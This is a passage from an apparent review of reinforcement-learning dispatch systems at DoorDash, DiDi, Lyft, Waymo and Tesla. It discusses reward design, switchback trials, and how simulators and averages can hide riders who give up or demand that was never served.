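Tang and colleagues, Jacobsen and colleagues and Bao and colleagues all worked in simulators. A company with real customers may not want a learned policy to control all of its dispatch. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning from Delayed Marketplace Feedback for Objective-Weight Adaptation* (Wu, Hou and Xie, 2026) describes a more cautious design that DoorDash has deployed. DoorDash delivers food, not passengers, but it faces a similar choice. Its software can give a courier one order or a batch of several. Batching saves couriers' time but can make customers wait longer.

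DoorDash already had an optimiser that assigns orders to couriers, with a fixed weight on fast delivery. Wu and colleagues kept it and made each store an agent that adjusts that weight. About every 20 seconds, the agent multiplies the weight by 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2. A lower multiplier makes the optimiser more likely to batch orders, and 1.0 leaves the old system unchanged. The agent uses only the number of outstanding deliveries, how long couriers wait at the store, and how scarce couriers are nearby. All stores share one small neural network with about 420 parameters.

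The reward is the negative average, over the deliveries in a region, of

α × delivery time + β × extra courier time

Delivery time runs from the order to the drop-off. Extra courier time is the time from a courier's acceptance to the drop-off, minus the time a direct trip from store to customer would take. Every store in a region receives the same reward because stores compete for the same couriers. Like any global reward, this shared reward gives a noisy signal about what one store's choice achieved, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge.

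They trained the agents on records instead of letting them learn by trial and error across the whole service. To collect the records, they chose 0.5% of regions (about 20) at random every two hours. For two days the software picked multipliers at random there, and for two more days it followed a first version of the policy half of the time. This produced about 3.5 million examples. Training then lowered the estimated value of choices that rarely appeared in the records, because estimates based on few examples can easily be too high.

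Before deployment, Wu and colleagues checked how the policy responded to different reward weights. It chose lower multipliers when courier efficiency had more weight and higher ones when speed did, which confirms that the weights change behaviour in the intended direction. They chose α = 0.9 because the policy then used a balanced mix of multipliers rather than nearly always favouring batching or speed. That balance doesn't show that 0.9 reflects what customers want, because a varied mix of actions is not in itself good service.

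The narrow range of actions also limits the damage from a bad policy and how much the agent can improve. The agent can change the speed weight by at most 20%, far less than the difference between 4:1 and 8:1 in San Francisco, and the optimiser still enforces all its other rules.

### A switchback test in 4,000 regions

DoorDash used a switchback test, which switches a whole region back and forth between the old system and the new one. If only half of a region's customers had received the new system, the two groups would have shared couriers, and a change for one group would have affected the other. Switching whole regions avoids most of this problem. Wu and colleagues divided the service into about 4,000 regions and, every two hours for two weeks, assigned each at random to one of the two systems, which gave them about 670,000 periods to compare. One system can still affect the other's results,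 because couriers cross regional borders and backlogs carry over from one period to the next, so they also monitored carryover.

The table shows the effects after a statistical adjustment that removes some random variation. A p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the new system had no effect.

| Measure | Old system | Effect, all day | p | Effect, dinner | p |
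|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders batched | 47.52% | +0.495 points | <0.001 | +0.600 points | 0.010 |
| Courier time per delivery | 1,163 s | −1.3 s | 0.019 | −1.3 s | 0.042 |
| Courier's wait at the store | 277 s | −0.9 s | 0.004 | −1.0 s | 0.041 |
| Delivery time | 1,956 s | +1.0 s | 0.264 | +0.9 s | 0.633 |
| More than 20 minutes late | 2.09% | −0.012 points | 0.237 | −0.037 points | 0.040 |

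The figures for the old system cover the whole day. Couriers saved time, and neither delivery time nor lateness changed significantly overall. At dinner, about four fewer orders in 10,000 were very late (p = 0.040), but this is weak evidence because the table contains ten comparisons.

All these effects are small. The courier time saved is 0.1% of a delivery, which adds up only because DoorDash handles so many deliveries. Delivery time may also have changed, even though the measured change wasn't significant. The p-value implies a plausible range from about 0.7 seconds faster to 2.7 seconds slower. No customer would notice either, but the best estimate of the delay is nearly as large as the courier time saved. If β was 0.1, so that the two weights add up to one, these estimates would mean the agents scored slightly worse on their own reward than the old system, though the difference could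 easily be chance.

The test therefore gives good evidence that a learned weight can increase batching in meal delivery without noticeably harming customers. It is weaker evidence for passenger fleets, because passengers in a shared car have to sit through any detour.

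## What simulations, live trials and public records show

Most results so far come from simulators, which can make poor service look good. A simulation may measure only the riders who got a car, be built from records that omit everyone else, or assume that traffic and riders never react to the dispatcher. Live trials and public records avoid some of these problems but have other gaps.

### Riders who drop out of the average

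*Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II* (2026), a simulation study of offering one ride to several drivers, uses a common measure of waiting, the average time to a match, which excludes riders who were never matched. The average is about 39 seconds when the first driver to accept gets the ride.

Averaging waits only over people who get a car makes waits look too short, and it can make an improvement look like a decline. Suppose 100 people request a car. Eighty get one after an average of four minutes, and 20 give up after ten minutes. A new dispatcher then reaches ten of those 20 after nine minutes and changes nothing else. The reported average rises from four minutes to about 4.6, even though ten more people get a car.

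| | Old dispatcher | New dispatcher |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of riders who got a car | 4.0 min | 4.6 min |
| Average wait, including those who gave up | 5.2 min | 5.1 min |
| Share of all requests picked up within ten minutes | 80% | 90% |

The usual average wait leaves out people who give up, so it rises when ten more people get a ride, even though nobody waits longer. Including the time people waited before giving up makes the average move in the right direction, but it still understates the problem because they would have had to wait even longer for a car. The share of all riders requesting a car who are picked up within a set time can be calculated without guessing how much longer.

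An average also hides the longest waits, so researchers should report results for the slowest-served tenth of riders separately, and count those who gave up as the slowest served. In this example, that tenth got no car under either dispatcher. Researchers also need to report results by district, because the average in the earlier centre-and-suburb example looked best when the suburb had no service.

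### Demand missing from the records

Like the scooter studies, many ride-hailing simulators treat recorded trips as total demand. If 20 people an hour want a taxi in a district and only five find one, the records show a demand of five. A controller trained on these records learns to send enough cars for five people, and the simulator reports that 100% of demand was met when the true figure is 25%. If the company then uses this controller, its new trip records will seem to confirm that few people there want a ride.

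The bias therefore favours places that already have good service. A company can reduce this bias by training on requests instead of trips. If it has only trip records, it can estimate a district's demand from the hours when idle cars were there, because a shortage of cars was then less likely to limit trips. It can also send extra cars to the district at random times and count how many riders appear.

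Public data on Waymo show some of this missing demand. Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*, compiled from files of the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), the state's robotaxi regulator, lists 3.9 million requests for the last quarter of 2025, of which Waymo fulfilled 95.5%. A list of completed trips would have left out the other 175,000 or so. Even request data exclude people who see a long wait or a high price and close the app without ordering, so a platform should also log those visits.

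### Traffic and riders that never react

Zhao and colleagues' simulator ignores congestion and calculates travel time as distance divided by a fixed speed. At 35 km/h, a pickup 2 km away takes 3.4 minutes, but if traffic slows to 15 km/h, it takes eight. A fixed speed therefore underestimates both rush-hour waits and how long each trip occupies a car. It also ignores the traffic that empty cars add, which favours controllers that move idle cars around a lot. Varying speeds by time of day would correct the rush-hour estimates, but accounting for the traffic from empty cars requires a model in which more cars mean slower roads.

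Riders in the simulator withdraw an order that stays unconfirmed for too long, but the model doesn't make them less likely to order again. It therefore leaves out future orders lost to bad service, which favours a reward for immediate throughput.

In an example with invented figures, two dispatchers in different cities each start with 1,000 requests a day. The first completes 92% of requests but gives 10% of riders a very long wait. The second completes 90% and gives 4% a very long wait. If a tenth of the badly served riders leave each week and nobody replaces them, the first dispatcher loses 1% of its requests a week and the second 0.4%. In a one-day simulation, the first would complete more trips. After four weeks, however, the second completes slightly more, and after ten weeks it completes 865 a day against 832.

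Live switchback tests don't measure how many riders leave because of a new system. The tests alternate between the old and new systems for the same riders, so anyone who leaves stops booking under both. To measure that loss, a company would have to keep whole cities on one system for months.

### DiDi's trial in five cities

*Reinforcement Learning in the Wild* (Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reports a live trial of the DiDi dispatcher that scores each match by its fare, the value of its destination and a pickup penalty. For two weeks, five cities alternated every three hours between a limited version of this dispatcher and a standard one that did not account for future income. The completion and answer rates below cover all requests.

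| City | Share of the data | Driver income | Completion rate | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 36% | +1.98% | +0.26% | +0.09% |
| II | 50% | +1.26% | +0.68% | +0.53% |
| IV | 8% | +0.28% | +0.45% | +0.46% |
| V | 4% | −0.74% | −0.82% | −0.87% |
| VI | 2% | +0.15% | −1.10% | −0.30% |
| Weighted average | | +1.34% | +0.42% | +0.30% |

Income rose about three times as much as the completion rate. If the two systems received similar requests, the average completed trip earned about 0.9% more, so most of the extra income came from more valuable trips rather than from serving more people. The trial did not measure waiting times.

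In the two smallest cities, a smaller share of riders completed a trip. This decline is not visible in the average because these cities supplied only 5% of the data. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues suspect that the standard method already works well where drivers and requests are sparse. The small declines could also be due to chance, since the results have no margins of error.

The gains were larger in simulation, where income in City I rose by 4.28% and the completion rate by 3.57%. The comparison is not exact, because the simulation tested the full version of the dispatcher against a rule that only minimised pickup distance. Alternating the dispatchers every three hours may also have made the live gains look smaller, because the old dispatcher benefited when the learned one left drivers in good places at the end of its turn.

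### Changing the reward in a live service

Papers on more recent DiDi trials include more information about riders. *EXHOLD* (Liu, Wan and Lu, 2026) describes a system that decides whether to offer a driver an order now or hold that pairing back in case a better one appears. DiDi tested it in five Brazilian cities from December 2025 to January 2026, alternating it every 30 minutes with an older system that used hand-set thresholds.

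EXHOLD's base reward is +1 for a completed trip and a fixed penalty for a cancellation, which is larger when the rider cancels than when the driver does. An adjustment increases the reward for holding back a bad match and reduces it for delaying a match that would have led to a completed trip. Two small terms make the controller less likely to hold a match when waits are already long. DiDi also ran versions without these additions in the live service. The table gives changes relative to the older system.

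| Reward | Completion rate | Driver income |
|---|---|---|
| Full | +0.49% | +0.50% |
| Without the waiting terms | +0.07% | −0.29% |
| Without the adjustment for holding | −0.47% | +0.03% |
| Outcomes only | −1.76% | −1.85% |

This is unusually direct evidence that a reward's terms affect service outside a simulator. Every version rewarded completed trips, yet the version that rewarded only outcomes completed fewer of them. Liu, Wan and Lu explain that without the adjustment, the controller cannot balance the benefits of holding against the harm of delaying good matches. Rewarding completed trips was not enough, because the controller also needed to learn which of its decisions helped to complete them.

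The full version also improved riders' experience. They cancelled 1.95% less often before a driver accepted and 1.99% less often afterwards. The average time from request to acceptance fell by 1.80%. This probably understates the improvement, because the average includes only accepted requests, and more long waits are counted when fewer riders give up. Drivers also accepted a larger share of all requests, so the system did not raise its completion rate by turning more riders away.

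With equal penalties for rider and driver cancellations, riders' cancellations after acceptance fell by 1.45% and drivers' cancellations fell by 0.92%. With heavier penalties for drivers' cancellations, the reductions were 1.20% for riders and 1.06% for drivers. Changing the weights shifted both results in the expected direction, but differences this small may be due to chance.

### A reward learned from completed trips

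Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ALIGN-HOLD*, replaced EXHOLD's hand-set reward with one learned from DiDi's records. They paired a decision that led to a completed trip with a similar one that did not, for example an offer of the same order to another driver. They then trained a network to give the successful decision a higher score, using the formula

P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of first − score of second))

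A decision that scores one point higher than another has a 73% probability of being the better of the two. The dispatcher was then trained to maximise these scores, except where decisions with similar scores had led to such different outcomes that the scores gave little information about the match.

DiDi compared this system with EXHOLD in five Brazilian cities for 28 days in May and June 2026. The completion rate rose by another 0.57% and driver income by 0.64%. Rider cancellations fell by 1.85% before acceptance and 2.07% afterwards. The time to acceptance fell by 0.20%, which was not statistically significant. Completion and income improved in all five cities and in both busy and quiet periods. The system held back almost the same share of pairings as EXHOLD, so its gains came from better choices of which pairings to hold back.

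The learned reward is still a proxy because it counts every completed trip as a success, whether the rider waits two minutes or 15. Long waits lower the score only if they make trips fail. The main results of both trials include the wait for a driver to accept but not the wait for pickup.

### Gains in simulation and in service

In *ProfiLLM*, Lyu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used language models to describe groups of riders and drivers, which helped DiDi's dispatcher predict who would accept or cancel. In simulation, total fares rose by up to 4.35%. In a 14-day live test in one city, total fares rose by 0.47%, completions rose by 0.33%, and cancellations before acceptance fell by 0.82%.

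However, simulations don't always overestimate gains. Liu and colleagues' dispatcher, GenMatch, raised total fares more in its live trials than in simulation, so it would be a mistake to correct every simulated result downwards.

Lyft uses driver earnings as the reward for the matching system it introduced in 2021. In *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023) report testing the system for weeks in most Lyft markets and estimate that it lets drivers serve millions of additional riders a year and adds over $30 million to annual revenue. Lyft provides hundreds of millions of trips a year, so ridership rose by roughly 1%. So an earnings reward can also help more people get a ride, as it did in several of the simulations.

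Uber must report to its regulator the percentage of requests for wheelchair-accessible rides in California that it completes. Uber's *Advice Letter No. 42A Supplement* (2026) applies a required minimum to this percentage. The measure includes people who never got a vehicle, but it covers only this service and doesn't test a dispatcher.

### Waymo's miles without passengers

Robotaxi companies have not published the reward functions of their dispatch systems. Their records can show what service is like, but outsiders cannot tell whether reward design caused good or bad results.

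Waymo reports its California mileage to the CPUC in three parts: miles driven while waiting or repositioning, miles driven to a rider, and miles with a passenger. *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles* (Abdelhalim, 2026) analysed the reports from August 2023 to December 2025, which cover 13.8 million trips. Passengers were on board for about 54% of the miles. The share was 36% in the first month and levelled off at 55–57% from mid-2025. By one estimate, drivers for services such as Uber and Lyft drive over 40% of their miles without passengers.

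Waymo's empty driving increased again in the third quarter of 2026. Hubbard reports 4.08 million rides, which is 3% fewer than in the previous quarter, but 18% more miles. In the table, the first two columns use monthly figures that Platform Aeronaut compiled from the regulator's files, and the third uses Hubbard's rounded totals.

| Miles per ride | July–Sept 2025 | April–June 2026 | July–Sept 2026 |
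|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting or repositioning | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| Driving to the rider | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| With a passenger | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Share of miles without a passenger | 44% | 41% | 48% |

Driving empty to a likely pickup spot can shorten waits without adding miles. Suppose a car is two miles from a theatre where someone will soon request a ride. If it drives there beforehand, the two miles count as repositioning and the rider hardly waits. If it stays put until the request, the same two miles count as driving to the rider, who has to wait. If instead no one requests a ride and the car drives there and back, all four miles are wasted.

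More repositioning, if effective, should shorten the drive to each rider. Waymo's drives to riders became about a fifth longer, which suggests that the extra empty miles did not bring cars closer to riders overall. Longer drives need not mean longer waits, though, because Waymo's cars were returning to freeways that quarter. Hubbard also suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, and that cars may have been preparing for service in new areas.

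Waiting times by district would help separate these explanations, but Waymo's public reports don't even show how many trips took place in each census tract. Under the April 2024 version of CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, companies in the pilot programmes must report how long each vehicle waits between passengers, but not how long passengers wait for a vehicle. They must also report requests for wheelchair-accessible rides that went unfulfilled because no suitable vehicle was available.

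### Waits for Tesla's robotaxis

Most evidence on Tesla's robotaxi wait times comes from journalists who tried to book rides. Reuters' *Tesla's robotaxi rollout features Texas-sized wait times* (Shirouzu, Kirkham and Garcia, 2026) describes tests in Dallas and Houston with long waits and sometimes no available cars. A Dallas reporter searched for 36 minutes before a car became available, and it was still 19 minutes away. Uber showed an eight-minute wait for the same trip, according to Electrek.

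In Austin, Reuters found waits of more than 15 minutes about half the time and no available cars in 27% of checks. An average of the waits shown in the app would leave out the checks that found no cars. In the Dallas test, the 19-minute wait shown in the app also didn't include the 36 minutes of searching.

Waymo's cars in Austin, which riders book through Uber, usually arrive in three to six minutes, or 10 to 15 at peak times, according to figures from the *Austin American-Statesman* cited by the Star-Telegram. The newspaper's reporters waited 29 and 13 minutes for two Tesla rides. But Waymo had five times as many vehicles in the city, so the comparison is weak evidence of which company dispatches better.

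Tesla had very few robotaxis. Axios' *Tesla launches Robotaxi service in Houston, but there's a catch* (2026) reports two in Houston at the launch in April and just over 40 in Austin, where they covered 244 square miles. In June, the fleet had 59 vehicles across three cities, according to Insurance Journal's *Tesla’s Robotaxi Falls Short With Long Waits and Stalled Rides* (2026). If 40 idle cars were scattered at random across the Austin area, the nearest would be about 1.2 miles from a rider on average, or almost four miles if only four were idle. A shortage of idle cars could therefore explain long waits regardless of the reward the dispatcher used.

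Tesla's California service doesn't provide data for a better comparison. Its permit is the same kind a limousine company holds and doesn't require the quarterly reports that Waymo files, according to Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.
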